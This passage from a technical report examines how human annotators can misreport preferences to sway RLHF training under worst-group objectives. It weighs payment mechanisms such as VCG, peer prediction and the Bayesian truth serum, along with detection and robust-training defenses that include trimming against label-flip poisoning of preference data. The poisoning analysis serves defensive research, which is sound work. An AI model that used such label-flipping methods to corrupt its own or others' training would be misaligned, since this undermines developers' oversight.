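These figures treat the fitted weights as everyone's true preferences, so they show how much a strategyproof method would lose if nobody lied, but not how much the other methods would lose if people did. The weights are also approximate. For the chatbot data, they correctly predicted 74.5% of the choices held out from the fitting.

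### Whether welfare floors are strategyproof

Since neither the median nor a random dictatorship reliably protects the worst off, a developer might want to add that protection separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to maximize average satisfaction while keeping every person or group above a welfare floor. A floor of zero ensures nobody does worse than they would with coin flips. The developer could also guarantee each person at least what a random dictatorship would give them, or limit how much anyone can lose.

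A worst-group objective achieves the highest floor that all groups can reach together. If the developer sets the floor at that level, the method picks the policy with the highest average among those that maximize the minimum. The worst-group objective is therefore a special case of this approach, and lower floors give it less influence.

In the chatbot data, nobody fell below the floors, as intended. Higher floors reduced average satisfaction more, and most of the reduction was due to a small number of people who would otherwise have fallen below the floor.

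However, the developer has to work out from people's own reports whether they are above the floor. The analysis by Wojtowicz and colleagues supplies a test for whether floors are strategyproof, though they don't claim that floors pass it. A rule is strategyproof only if it in effect offers each person a menu of outcomes that depends solely on other people's reports, then gives them their favorite from that menu.

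Floors fail this test, as an original example shows. Suppose a chatbot faces two questions equally often. On the first, group A prefers one answer by 1 and group B prefers the opposite answer by 3. On the second, both groups prefer the same answer by 1. A then pretends to have no preference on the second question. The satisfaction figures add up both questions and count coin flips as zero.

| Floor | A's report | A's answer to the disputed question | A's true satisfaction | B's satisfaction |
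|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Truthful | Never | 0 | 2 |
| Zero | Feigns indifference | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible | Truthful | 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Highest possible | Feigns indifference | 62.5% of the time | 0.625 | 0.125 |

With a floor of zero and truthful reports, A loses 0.5 on the disputed question and gains 0.5 on the other, which puts it exactly at the floor. If A hides the gain, it appears to fall below the floor, and the developer compensates it on the disputed question. Lying thus gets A a better outcome that was available all along but that an honest report did not secure. Fixing the floor at zero in advance doesn't prevent the lie, because the developer still uses A's report to calculate whether A has reached the floor.

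A lower floor reduces the opportunities to gain from exaggerating, because the floor has no effect on the outcome when a group's reported satisfaction stays above it. But the floor exists to protect the groups near it, and a better-served group can imitate them by reporting low satisfaction.

### Limiting the gain instead of removing it

A developer who finds full strategyproofness too costly can settle for a cap on what a group gains. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, define groups by their favorite answer and propose that a group's influence should depend on its size. If group $k$ makes up a share $w_k$ of the population, then however its members misreport, the chatbot should give their favorite answer with a probability of at most

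$$\gamma_1 w_k+(1-\gamma_1)$$

The constant $\gamma_1$ is greater than 0 and at most 1, and higher values give stronger protection. At $\gamma_1=1$, a group with 10% of the population cannot push its favorite above 10%. At 0.9 the limit is 19%, and at 0.5 it is 55%, which would let a small group dominate the chatbot. The worst-group objective has no such limit, so in the sliding choice between groups A and B, A could take full control whatever its size.

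Kim and colleagues pair this limit with a guarantee called population-proportional alignment, which requires the probability of each group's favorite answer to be at least some fixed fraction of the group's share of the population. A random dictatorship satisfies both requirements perfectly, since it chooses each group's favorite with probability equal to the group's share. Standard RLHF without a KL penalty satisfies neither, because it always gives the answer with the highest reward, even if that answer is only barely ahead.

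Pooled comparisons don't show how many people favor each answer. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers in the order A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Both populations split evenly on every pair of answers, so their pooled labels look the same, even though A is the favorite of half the people in the first and of nobody in the second. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which group sizes are consistent with the comparisons, and choose a policy that respects both requirements given that uncertainty. Worst-group training already requires developers to record who gave which label, so they could estimate the shares more directly.

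Unlike strategyproofness, the limit still lets a group gain by misreporting, as long as its favorite answer stays under the cap. The proportional guarantee also applies only to people's favorite answers. In the earlier case of ten annotators with ten different favorites, it reserves no share for the second choice they have in common, because nobody ranks that answer first.

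## The case for payments

Medians and random dictatorships resist exaggeration by ignoring how strongly people feel. With payments, a developer can take strength of feeling into account, because charging groups for influence gives them a reason not to ask for more than they want. A developer can also pay annotators for labels that appear honest. Charging groups works well when training maximizes the sum of their satisfaction, but no system of charges makes honesty optimal when training maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. Paying annotators avoids that problem but is less reliable when they care about the resulting model or coordinate their answers.

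### Charging groups for their effect on others

The standard way to charge groups is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, developed between 1961 and 1973. Each group reports how much money each option is worth to it. The developer picks the option with the highest total reported value and charges each group for the loss its participation causes the others.

Suppose a satisfaction score of 1 is worth $1,000 to either group in the valley. The balanced answer is then worth $500 to each group, and the farmers' answer is worth $750 to the farmers and $375 to the fishers. The farmers' answer wins because its total value is $1,125, compared with $1,000 for the balanced answer. Without the farmers, the fishers would have had the balanced answer, so the farmers pay the $125 that the fishers lose. The fishers pay nothing, because the farmers' answer would also have won without them.

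The fishers can still get the balanced answer by repeating their earlier lie that the farmers' answer is worth nothing to them. But the lie costs the farmers $250, which the fishers now have to pay. The balanced answer is worth only $125 more to the fishers than the farmers' answer, so they end up $125 worse off than if they had been honest.

In general, if $v_j(x)$ is group $j$'s reported value for option $x$ and $x^*$ is the chosen option, group $i$ pays

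$$p_i=\max_x\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x)-\sum_{j\neq i}v_j(x^*)$$

The group cannot influence the first term, so its true value for $x^*$ minus its payment equals the total value across all groups minus a constant. The group wants that total to be as high as possible, and the developer maximizes it if the group tells the truth. The argument requires *quasi-linear utility*, meaning that each group's benefit is its value for the outcome minus the money it pays.

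### Payments for fine-tuning with several groups

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts VCG to chatbot training for customers such as hospitals or company departments that share one model and split its cost. Each group reports its size and a complete reward model, and training maximizes the sum of everyone's satisfaction minus a penalty such as the KL penalty.

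Without payments, a group can gain by lying in most cases. Suppose a group gives every answer some positive value but likes some answers more than others. Sun and colleagues prove that it can always gain by understating the value of its least-liked answer, whatever the other groups report. The penalty keeps every answer possible, so the group can always make its least-liked answer less likely. If that answer is already worth 0 to the group, the group can still gain by lying if a further mathematical condition holds, which they argue is very likely.

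Their payment rule has the same form as VCG, but it includes the penalty when measuring the loss to the others. The table shows an original calculation that applies the rule to the valley, with $\beta=0.1$ and a starting model that gives both answers equally often. Money is measured in units of satisfaction.

| Farmers' report | Farmers' answer given | Farmers' satisfaction | Charge | Satisfaction minus charge |
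|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 78% | 0.694 | 0.069 | 0.625 |
| Balanced answer worth 0 | 99.8% | 0.750 | 0.149 | 0.601 |

The lie gets the farmers more of what they want, but it raises their charge by more than it raises their satisfaction. With a KL penalty, any other payment rule that makes honesty optimal can differ from this one only by amounts that a group's own report doesn't affect. Even if the developer's reward model is off by as much as $\varepsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain at most $2w\varepsilon$ by misreporting its preferences.

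The main practical drawback is the extra computation. To work out what each group owes, the developer has to train another model without that group, so five groups require six training runs. To reduce the computation, Sun and colleagues suggest either reusing models saved during the main run, which weakens the guarantee of honesty, or stopping the extra runs early, which preserves it but can make some charges negative.

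They tested the rule on versions of Llama-2 7B, a small language model. In one task, one group cared about harmlessness and the other about humor. In another, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. A group could overstate its size or report a reward model that was further from the other group's preferences. Both lies increased its satisfaction, but honesty was best in every setting once the group had to pay. The groups were simulated and the developer chose from a limited set of blended models, so the experiment confirms that the arithmetic works on real models but provides little evidence of how people would respond to such charges.

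The method relies on an objective that adds up the groups' satisfaction. Sun and colleagues state that the method does not apply to the MaxMin-RLHF objective. That leaves open whether another system of charges would work.

### Why charges cannot rescue the worst-group objective

In the sliding choice between groups A and B, suppose that A's satisfaction at setting $x$ is $ax$ and B's is $1-x$. The developer maximizes the lower of the two by setting $ax=1-x$, which gives

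$$x=\frac{1}{1+a}$$

The setting is 1/2 when $a=1$ and 1/3 when $a=2$. A gets a lower setting when it values $x$ more, because it needs less $x$ to reach the same satisfaction as B.

Suppose the developer charges A an amount $p_1$ for reporting $a=1$ and $p_2$ for reporting $a=2$. For honesty to be optimal in both cases, the charges must satisfy

$$\tfrac12-p_1\geq\tfrac13-p_2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac23-p_2\geq 1-p_1$$

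Under the first condition, the higher setting can cost at most 1/6 more than the lower one, or A would claim $a=2$ when the truth is $a=1$. Under the second, it must cost at least 1/3 more, or A would claim $a=1$ when the truth is $a=2$. No pair of prices satisfies both conditions, even if the developer adjusts the prices to B's report.

The rule fails a general test called *weak monotonicity*. Suppose that a group's report changes from $v$ to $v'$ while all other reports stay the same, and the outcome changes from $x$ to $x'$. Weak monotonicity requires

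$$v(x)-v(x')\geq v'(x)-v'(x')$$

In other words, the outcome may move only to an option that has gained value relative to the old outcome in the group's report. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) note in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* that every truthful mechanism meets this condition, and that when the possible reports form a convex set, meeting it also guarantees that suitable payments exist. Here the left side is 1/6 and the right side is 1/3.

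The same conflict appears in the valley. An extra charge of 0.5 for the farmers' answer would deter the farmers from claiming that the balanced answer is worthless, since the switch is worth only 0.25 to them. But suppose the farmers' community honestly scored the balanced answer at 0.05 and the farmers' answer at 0.075. The worst-group objective would then choose the farmers' answer, but the switch would be worth only 0.025 to them. Any charge high enough to deter better-off farmers from imitating this community would make its members regret telling the truth.

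Rescaling everyone's satisfaction to run from 0 to 1 removes this problem for scores that differ only in scale, but not in general. Suppose A values a setting of 0.4 at 0.6 and a setting of 0.5 at 0.9. The developer then chooses 0.4. If A instead values those settings at 0.45 and 0.5, the developer chooses 0.5. No extra charge for 0.5 works in both cases, because it would have to be at least 0.3 to deter the first version of A from reporting the second version's scores, and at most 0.05 for the second version to accept it.

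### What Roberts' theorem allows

The economist Kevin Roberts proved in 1979 which rules a developer can make truthful with payments. The theorem, which Mishra and Sen (2010) restate in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, has several conditions. There must be a finite number of options, at least three, and some set of reports must lead to each option. Participants must have quasi-linear utility, and their values for the options may be any numbers at all. If honesty is always optimal and the rule doesn't use chance, the rule must then choose the option that maximizes

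$$\sum_i\lambda_i v_i(x)-\kappa(x)$$

The weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative, with at least one positive, and $\kappa(x)$ is a fixed handicap for each option. The minimum does not have this form, because the group that determines it changes with the reports.

Developers often use scores with a limited range, where Roberts' theorem can fail. Mishra and Sen give an example with two people, three options and values between 0 and 1 in which another kind of rule is truthful. But they prove that the theorem's conclusion holds for such ranges when the rule treats all options alike, giving none a handicap. The worst-group objective does treat options alike, so limiting the range of scores doesn't make it truthful.

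A developer can still favor a disadvantaged group by giving it a larger fixed weight, but has to base that weight on something other than the group's reported satisfaction, such as evidence that the chatbot makes more errors in the group's language. Unlike the worst-group objective, a fixed weight would not respond to dissatisfaction that appears only in the group's own labels.

### A proved limit on worst-case goals

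Theorists have also asked how close a truthful method can come to a goal that concerns only the worst-off participant. In 1999, Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen studied an organizer who assigns tasks to machines and wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. Each machine's owner privately knows how long the machine would take on each task and wants to maximize payment minus working time.

VCG gives each task to the machine that does it fastest, which can produce a bad schedule. Suppose ten machines have to do ten tasks. One machine takes 0.99 hours per task and the others take 1 hour. VCG gives all ten tasks to the faster machine, which needs 9.9 hours to do them. If each machine did one task, the work would be finished in one hour.

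Nisan and Ronen conjectured, and Christodoulou and colleagues proved, that with $n$ machines, no truthful method without randomness can guarantee a finishing time less than $n$ times the best possible. The theorem holds for any payments and unlimited computation, and it assumes that each machine can have a different, private time for every task. Randomness can reduce this ratio by at most about half. Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* that no method can guarantee a ratio below $(n+1)/2$, even if honesty only has to be optimal on average. For ten machines, this bound is 5.5, and a known method achieves 7.5.

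These numbers do not transfer directly to chatbots, because each task goes to one machine while every group shares the chatbot. The main positive result does not transfer directly either. If each machine has only one private number, its speed, payments can make it in owners' interest to report truthfully under the exact best schedule. This works because a slower machine can be given less work, which is what its owner wants. In the sliding choice, A also has only one private number, but the worst-group objective gives A less of what it wants when A values it more.

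### Who can afford to pay

Even where charges make honesty optimal, they measure preferences by what groups would pay. Suppose the farmers would pay $1,000 for their answer, while the poorer fishers would pay only $400 to keep the balanced one, even though the choice matters more to the fishers' lives. VCG chooses the farmers' answer and charges the farmers $400.

That money goes to the developer. If the developer passed it on to the fishers, the fishers could raise their compensation by exaggerating their loss. If they claimed that the balanced answer was worth $990 to them, they would receive $990 and the farmers' answer would still win.

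A developer could instead count each dollar from the fishers three times, using a fixed weight, which Roberts' theorem permits. The balanced answer would then win by $1,200 to $1,000. Under the weighted version of VCG, the fishers would pay $1,000 divided by their weight of 3, or about $333, which they can afford. The developer could base the weight on income records, which are harder to falsify than labels.

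Tight budgets cause a further problem because they break the assumption of quasi-linear utility. A group with $400 might pay $300 extra for one option over another when the second is free, but if the second already cost $350, the group would have only $50 left to offer. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) studies such preferences when there are three or more options. It considers truthful rules that don't use chance, can choose any option, never pay participants, and never leave an honest participant worse off than with their least-liked option for free. If participants may have any quasi-linear preferences, adding even one preference in which the extra amount someone would pay depends on what they already pay leaves only dictatorships, in which one fixed participant chooses from a list of priced options.

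### Paying annotators for honest labels

In ordinary RLHF, by contrast, developers pay annotators. A developer could pay more for honest labels, but preferences have no correct answers to check the labels against. Paying annotators to agree with the majority would give those in the minority a reason to lie.

*Peer prediction* instead uses each person's opinion as evidence about what others will report. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes the original version, in which a person does best by being honest if others are honest, as long as each opinion is informative about the rest. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a version for pairwise labels.

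Suppose an annotator says that answer *a* is better than answer *b*. One colleague compares a third answer, *c*, with *b*, and another compares *c* with *a*. The annotator earns 2 points if *c* beats *b* but loses to *a*, loses 2 points if *c* beats *a* but loses to *b*, and otherwise gets nothing. If the annotator says that *b* is better, the gains and losses switch.

To see why honesty pays, suppose that all annotators share one ranking of the three answers, but this annotator knows only that *a* beats *b*. Three rankings remain, and all are equally likely:

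| Shared ranking, best first | Points for honesty | Points for lying |
|---|---|---|
| *c*, *a*, *b* | 0 | 0 |
| *a*, *c*, *b* | 2 | −2 |
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 0 | 0 |

An honest labeler earns 2/3 of a point on average, and one who lies loses 2/3. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty remains the best response when labels are noisy, including under the Bradley-Terry model, if everyone's labels reflect the same underlying qualities.

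The researchers tested the payment rule on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people. With the real rankings, over 75% of people would have earned a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. For the main test, the researchers selected people of similar age and background to fit the assumption of shared tastes.

Peer prediction can avoid the weak monotonicity result because it only has to make honesty optimal when the others are honest, whereas charges had to make it optimal whatever the others reported. A person's true opinion also changes what they expect others to say, so the same report can have a different expected payment for an honest person and a liar.

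### When annotators care about the resulting model

Chen and colleagues assume that annotators want only to maximize their pay. They explicitly leave out anyone who wants to distort the ranking, as the farmers in the valley do.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) reports an experiment suggesting that large enough payments can overcome a competing motive. Under the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of people say yes and the typical prediction was 20%, a yes scores $\ln(0.3/0.2)=0.41$. People who hold an opinion tend to expect it to be more common than others do, so each person can expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

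Weaver and Prelec asked 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. Some participants earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize, and some could win $25 if their truth-serum score was in the top third.

| Payment | Invented items people claimed to recognize |
|---|---|
| Neither incentive | 20% |
| 10 cents per claimed item | 42% |
| Truth serum | 14% |
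| Both | 14% |

The researchers deliberately made honesty pay more than lying. Claiming to recognize everything would have earned a typical participant in the last group another $4.17, while the chance of winning $25 was worth about $8.33. They also told participants that the scoring rewarded honesty, which may have influenced behavior by itself. In a later experiment without that explanation, people claimed to recognize fewer invented items as they saw what their earlier answers had earned.

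The developer may not know how much annotators care about the model. Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023), in *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives*, study people who forecast an event and also have a stake in the decision that depends on their forecasts. If their combined stakes can reach $\gamma$ and the payment budget is $B$, then in some cases the decision must differ from the intended one by at least

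$$\frac{\gamma}{B}\times\text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity measures how strongly the intended decision responds to people's beliefs. Doubling the budget halves this bound, but no finite budget brings it to zero. These forecasts are easier to reward than preferences, because the organizer eventually learns whether the event happened. Wüthrich and colleagues know of no peer prediction method that handles outside stakes. They do find that a finite budget can be enough if the stakes come only from a briber, who will stop once bribes cost more than the influence is worth.

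Paying for honesty also costs more per person in a small group, because each member's lie has more effect on the outcome. In the earlier sliding choice, one member's lie moved the setting by 0.05 in a group of 10 but by only 0.0005 in a group of 1,000. If a unit of satisfaction is worth $1,000 to each person, the lie is worth $50 in the small group and 50 cents in the large one. A $1 reward for honesty would deter someone acting alone from lying in the large group, but not in the small one.

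### When annotators coordinate

Developers use worst-group objectives because groups disagree, but disagreement undermines peer prediction. Chen and colleagues warn that an annotator whose pay depends on the reports of people with opposite tastes may gain by misreporting. The developer could compare farmers only with other farmers, but the farmers might then coordinate their reports.

Suppose the farmers' true ranking of three answers has a reward gap of 1 between neighbors, and they choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under the rule by Chen and colleagues, an honest farmer earns about 0.33 points on average across the three possible comparisons. If the farmers instead agree on a false ranking and always follow it, each earns 0.67. This report's calculation doesn't contradict the theorem by Chen and colleagues, which compares honesty only with strategies that treat every pair of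 answers alike. They acknowledge that other strategies may pay more, but expect these to require complex coordination. But a group with a common interest may find it easy to agree on one ranking.

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants playing a repeated game with peer prediction payments also coordinated on answers that revealed nothing about what they had observed. Most players without such payments were consistently truthful. Paying for honesty can therefore make annotators less honest if they would have been honest anyway.

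Annotators can also coordinate without talking if they all notice the same irrelevant feature. They might always choose the longer answer, for example, which takes less effort than judging quality. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that when people can observe more than one signal, no peer prediction method that works in all the settings the paper considers can guarantee that honesty is the best equilibrium for everyone. Checking some reports against known correct answers requires fewer checks on its own than when combined with peer prediction, but a developer has no known correct answer for what the farmers prefer.

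## The case for detecting strategic labels

A developer who does not want to change the worst-group objective or pay annotators can instead look for false labels, give them less weight, or make training robust to them. The argument for this approach is that the objective works as intended when labels are truthful. However, most of the available tests come from research on careless annotators, who behave quite differently from people who lie for a purpose.

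### Asking the same question twice

The simplest test repeats a question and checks whether the annotator gives the same answer. It catches people who click at random, but someone who exaggerates can score better on it than an honest annotator. The valley's farmers truthfully pick their own answer over the balanced one 56% of the time, so an honest farmer who answers twice will contradict themselves 49% of the time. If the farmers fake a larger gap by picking their answer 68% of the time, they contradict themselves 44% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that in pooled RLHF, the more certainty an annotator feigns, the more they gain. An annotator who feigned complete certainty would always give the same answer and pass every repeated question.

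Feigned indifference has the opposite effect. If a group picks its favorite 62% of the time instead of a truthful 88%, its contradictions rise from 21% to 47%. A developer who removed these annotators for being erratic would stop the lie but also remove everyone who is sincerely indifferent.

Honest people also contradict themselves more often than the test assumes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many labels do not record a stable preference. Decades of survey research show that people answer questions they have no opinion on, form preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind, and interpret the same question in different ways. The researchers looked for these patterns in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, one person rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people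 rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

When the same person rated two PluriHarms prompts that meant the same thing, the ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 cases. This rate is uncertain because the cases come from only three pairs of prompts and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have real preferences when one answer is clearly better. They expect such preferences to be missing most often on questions about values, where groups are also most likely to disagree.

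If they are right, a contradiction is weak evidence of lying. A person with no settled preference also has no true satisfaction to understate. Repeating a question also doesn't reveal differences in interpretation, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and someone who always takes it to mean "supportive" will each answer consistently.

### Checking annotators against one another

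Another common approach compares annotators with their peers. The 1979 Dawid-Skene model assumes that every question has a correct answer and every annotator has an unknown accuracy. It estimates the answers from the labels, scores each annotator against those answers, and repeats both steps, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators.

Suppose five annotators start with an assumed accuracy of 70%, and four of them prefer one answer. The model assigns a 93% probability to the majority being right, so the dissenter gets only 7% of the credit for a correct label. The dissenter would have received 99% by joining the majority. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, prove that this kind of weighting is not truthful, because annotators can raise their apparent reliability by siding with the majority.

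The effect accumulates if the developer updates the weights over time. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) describes a system in which the weight of anyone who agrees with the consensus more often than not gradually rises to the maximum. This is reasonable for sorting products, because most products have a correct category. In the valley, the same rule would reduce the influence of whichever community had fewer annotators.

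Comparing farmers only with other farmers would expose a few people who had joined the group to distort its labels. But as with peer prediction, if most farmers coordinated, the model would give lower scores to the few who stayed honest.

### Weighting annotators by their track record

Agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy, so some researchers score annotators against what actually happens. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, consider a developer who collects feedback in rounds. Each annotator $i$ reports a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the first of two answers is better. The developer later learns the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the first answer proved better and 0 if it did not, and updates the annotator's weight by

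$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\left(1-\alpha\,(\hat{p}_i-o)^2\right)$$

averaging the squared error over the round's questions. The step size $\alpha$ determines how severely the developer punishes errors.

Under squared error, annotators who want a high weight do best by reporting their true beliefs. Suppose an annotator believes the first answer has a 60% chance of proving better. Reporting 0.6 gives an expected penalty of 0.24, and exaggerating to 0.8 raises it to 0.28. Other scoring rules can reward exaggeration. In an example by Hao and Duan, an annotator gets full weight for a report within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight for one within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. An annotator who believes the chance is 60% then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting 0.6 and a weight of 0.6 from reporting 0.8.

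They also prove that, over $T$ rounds with $N$ annotators, the developer's total squared error exceeds that of the single best annotator by at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}$$

With five annotators and 500 rounds, this is about 0.12 per round. In a simulation of that size, the most accurate annotator's share of the total weight rose from 20% to over 90%. Even if the developer records the wrong outcome with probability up to $\varepsilon$, an annotator's best report differs from the truth by at most $\varepsilon$.

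In the 2026 paper, the method beat every alternative when tested on GPT-2, fine-tuned to tell whether radio channels are busy. But the developer can later check the correct answers to this task, and can use road sensors to check the paper's traffic questions. Hao and Duan acknowledge that such checks are unavailable in ordinary crowdsourcing. The 2024 version uses customers' experience as the outcome instead, which works if annotators believe that customers share their tastes. Suppose a farmer prefers an answer 90% of the time but knows that only 30% of customers do. The farmer's expected penalty is 0.57 for reporting 0.9 and 0.21 for reporting 0.3, so the rule rewards predicting other people's preferences instead of expressing the farmers' own.

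Scoring farmers only against customers who farm would solve that problem, but those customers have the same reason to exaggerate. The method is also designed to find the best annotator and shrink the others' weights toward zero, whereas a worst-group objective is meant to take several groups' views into account.

Both papers assume that annotators want as much weight as possible. Someone who cares about one particular behavior could gain weight by answering other questions honestly and then lie about that behavior. With five annotators and 500 rounds, the recommended step size is about 0.054, so even a completely false report in one round reduces the annotator's weight by at most 5.4%.

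### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer may not need to know who lied if training can withstand a limited number of false labels. The damage such labels do depends on what the developer measures. In an experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers randomly swapped a share of the labels used to train two reward models. They tracked accuracy (how often the model ranked a pair correctly) and the margin (the average gap between the scores of the better and the worse answer). Halving the margin took 16.3% false labels for one model and 32.6% for the other. This is roughly what the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, since randomly flipping 20% of labels halves a true gap of 2. Accuracy did not fall at the same rate as the margin, so a developer who monitors only accuracy could miss the change. The margin matters for a worst-group objective because a group that feigns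 indifference is trying to shrink it.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proposes a defense for cases where at most $K$ labels are false. The method removes the $K$ comparisons whose labels would do the most damage if flipped, or gives them less weight, without trying to identify which labels are false. The developer can find these comparisons in advance because, in the simplified model the paper studies, flipping a label shifts each training update by a fixed amount that depends only on how different the two answers are.

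The researchers tested this on 160,000 comparisons, flipping 30% of the labels as a deliberately severe stress test. They then measured how far the resulting model was from one trained on the original labels, with 0 meaning no difference.

| Which labels the attacker flipped | No trimming | Reduced weight | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with the greatest potential effect | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.018 |
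| Those that best served a chosen goal | 0.130 | 0.123 | 0.118 |

In the second row, all three columns include an additional penalty for moving away from the starting model. A person who wants a particular chatbot resembles the attacker in that row, against whom trimming helped much less.

The method also needs a good estimate of $K$. If the developer guesses too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if the guess is too high, the method discards more honest labels. When few labels are false, losing that information can do more harm than the attack would have. Trimming could particularly harm a group with unusual tastes, because it removes comparisons between very different answers, which may be the ones that show how the group differs from others.

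Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, show how focusing on bad outcomes makes false labels more harmful. They study a system that maximizes its average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of its attempts at a task. If an adversary flips at most $C$ labels over $K$ attempts, the main terms in their bound on the total loss are proportional to

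$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{C}{\alpha}$$

If the system considers only the worst 10% of attempts instead of all of them, the upper limit on loss from ordinary uncertainty grows about threefold, and the limit on loss from false labels grows tenfold. These are not measured losses, and they concern the worst attempts under a single reward function, not the worst-off group. But a worst-group objective concentrates influence in a similar way, since an error in one group's score can determine the minimum by itself.

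Robust training assumes that false labels make up a limited share of the data. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) makes the same assumption when it estimates several reward functions at once. If all the farmers exaggerate, a worst-group method that fits their reward model only to their labels has no honest majority to rely on.

Assuming a limit on how much each farmer lies would not let the developer detect exaggeration either. Moving from 56% to 68% takes about 12 flipped labels per 100 comparisons. If the developer sees 68% and assumes that up to 12% of labels are false, the true rate could be anywhere from 56% to 80%, so the farmers might be exaggerating, honest or holding back. That range corresponds to a gap between 0.25 and 1.36.

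### Why labels alone cannot expose a consistent lie

Because feigned and sincere dissatisfaction can produce identical labels, every test that uses only labels has the same limit. Let $r$ be the false reward function that the farmers answer from. For any such test,

$$P(\text{flag}\mid \text{farmers pretend to have } r)=P(\text{flag}\mid \text{a community truly has } r)$$

A test that catches 80% of these liars therefore also flags 80% of the sincere people they imitate. With more labels or better statistics, the developer can estimate $r$ more precisely but still can't determine whether the annotators mean it. The tests for repeated answers and agreement have the same limitation, because both groups would contradict themselves equally often and agree with their peers equally well.

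Liars can still reveal themselves by imitating honest labelers badly, for example by flipping labels in a pattern that no plausible preferences would produce. But detection then depends on how well they lie, and a group with a common interest can share instructions on how to do it.

Asking annotators for reasons does not solve the problem of detecting strategic labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines a dataset in which annotators labeled posts as hateful or merely offensive and highlighted the words that justified their choice. Annotators who chose different labels highlighted about as much of the same text as those who agreed, with average overlaps of 0.586 and 0.568. The paper takes this as evidence that annotators had read carefully and disagreed about what the posts meant. It cannot determine whether the disagreements came from cultural background or individual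 interpretation, because the dataset has only three annotators per post and no information about who they are. Highlights would reveal even less about motives, since an annotator who lies can read just as carefully as an honest one.

### Information from outside the labels

One way for a developer to distinguish the farmers from a sincerely dissatisfied community is to run an experiment on the annotators. The developer tells a randomly chosen half of the farmers how training will use their labels and tells the other half nothing. If the informed farmers pick their own answer over the balanced one 68% of the time and the others do so 56% of the time, knowing the rule probably caused the difference. In a sincere community, the two halves should give similar answers. With about 270 comparisons in each half, each from a different farmer, the developer would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference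 as large as the farmers'.

Random assignment also controls for unstable preferences, because mood and wording affect both halves equally. The experiment measures how much a group exaggerates but doesn't show which members do it. Even so, the developer can then rely on the uninformed half's labels. The experiment fails if the uninformed half already knows the rule. A developer who has published the objective, or whose annotators talk to one another, may get only one chance to run it.

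The developer can make a weaker version of the same comparison using past reports. A shift in the farmers' labels just after the developer announced the rule would be suspicious, especially if many accounts changed in the same way at once. But a sudden drought could also change many farmers' views in the same week. The developer could check whether other groups' labels moved too, and whether the farmers' labels shifted only on questions where lying would benefit them. Neither check is conclusive, and people who expect the developer to use old labels as a baseline can start exaggerating early.

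The developer can test the claim more directly by giving people's choices real consequences. Suppose farmers say that a refusal is as good to them as the balanced answer. The developer could apply some of their choices between the two to their own accounts for a week. Farmers who were lying would lose an answer worth 0.5 to them each time they chose a refusal, while a community that truly found the answer worthless would lose nothing. As with payments, this deters lying more easily in a large group than in a small one.

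Everyday behavior can also help the developer detect strategic labels. Ghafouri and colleagues list predicting people's actual choices as one sign of a genuine preference. If farmers regularly ask the chatbot about the river and act on the balanced answer, they probably do not find it worthless. But the fishers might keep using a chatbot that serves them badly because they have no alternative, so continued use doesn't prove satisfaction. Annotators can also change their behavior if they learn that the developer is watching it.

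### How filters remove sincere minorities

Tests based on agreement wrongly accuse mainly people with unusual views, which skews the data. Random errors would remove some data but leave the overall mix of views about the same. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a survey of annotation practice, warns that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) gives the example of coded insults that most annotators miss and only members of the targeted minority recognize. A filter based on agreement would mark those members as unreliable because they recognized the insults.

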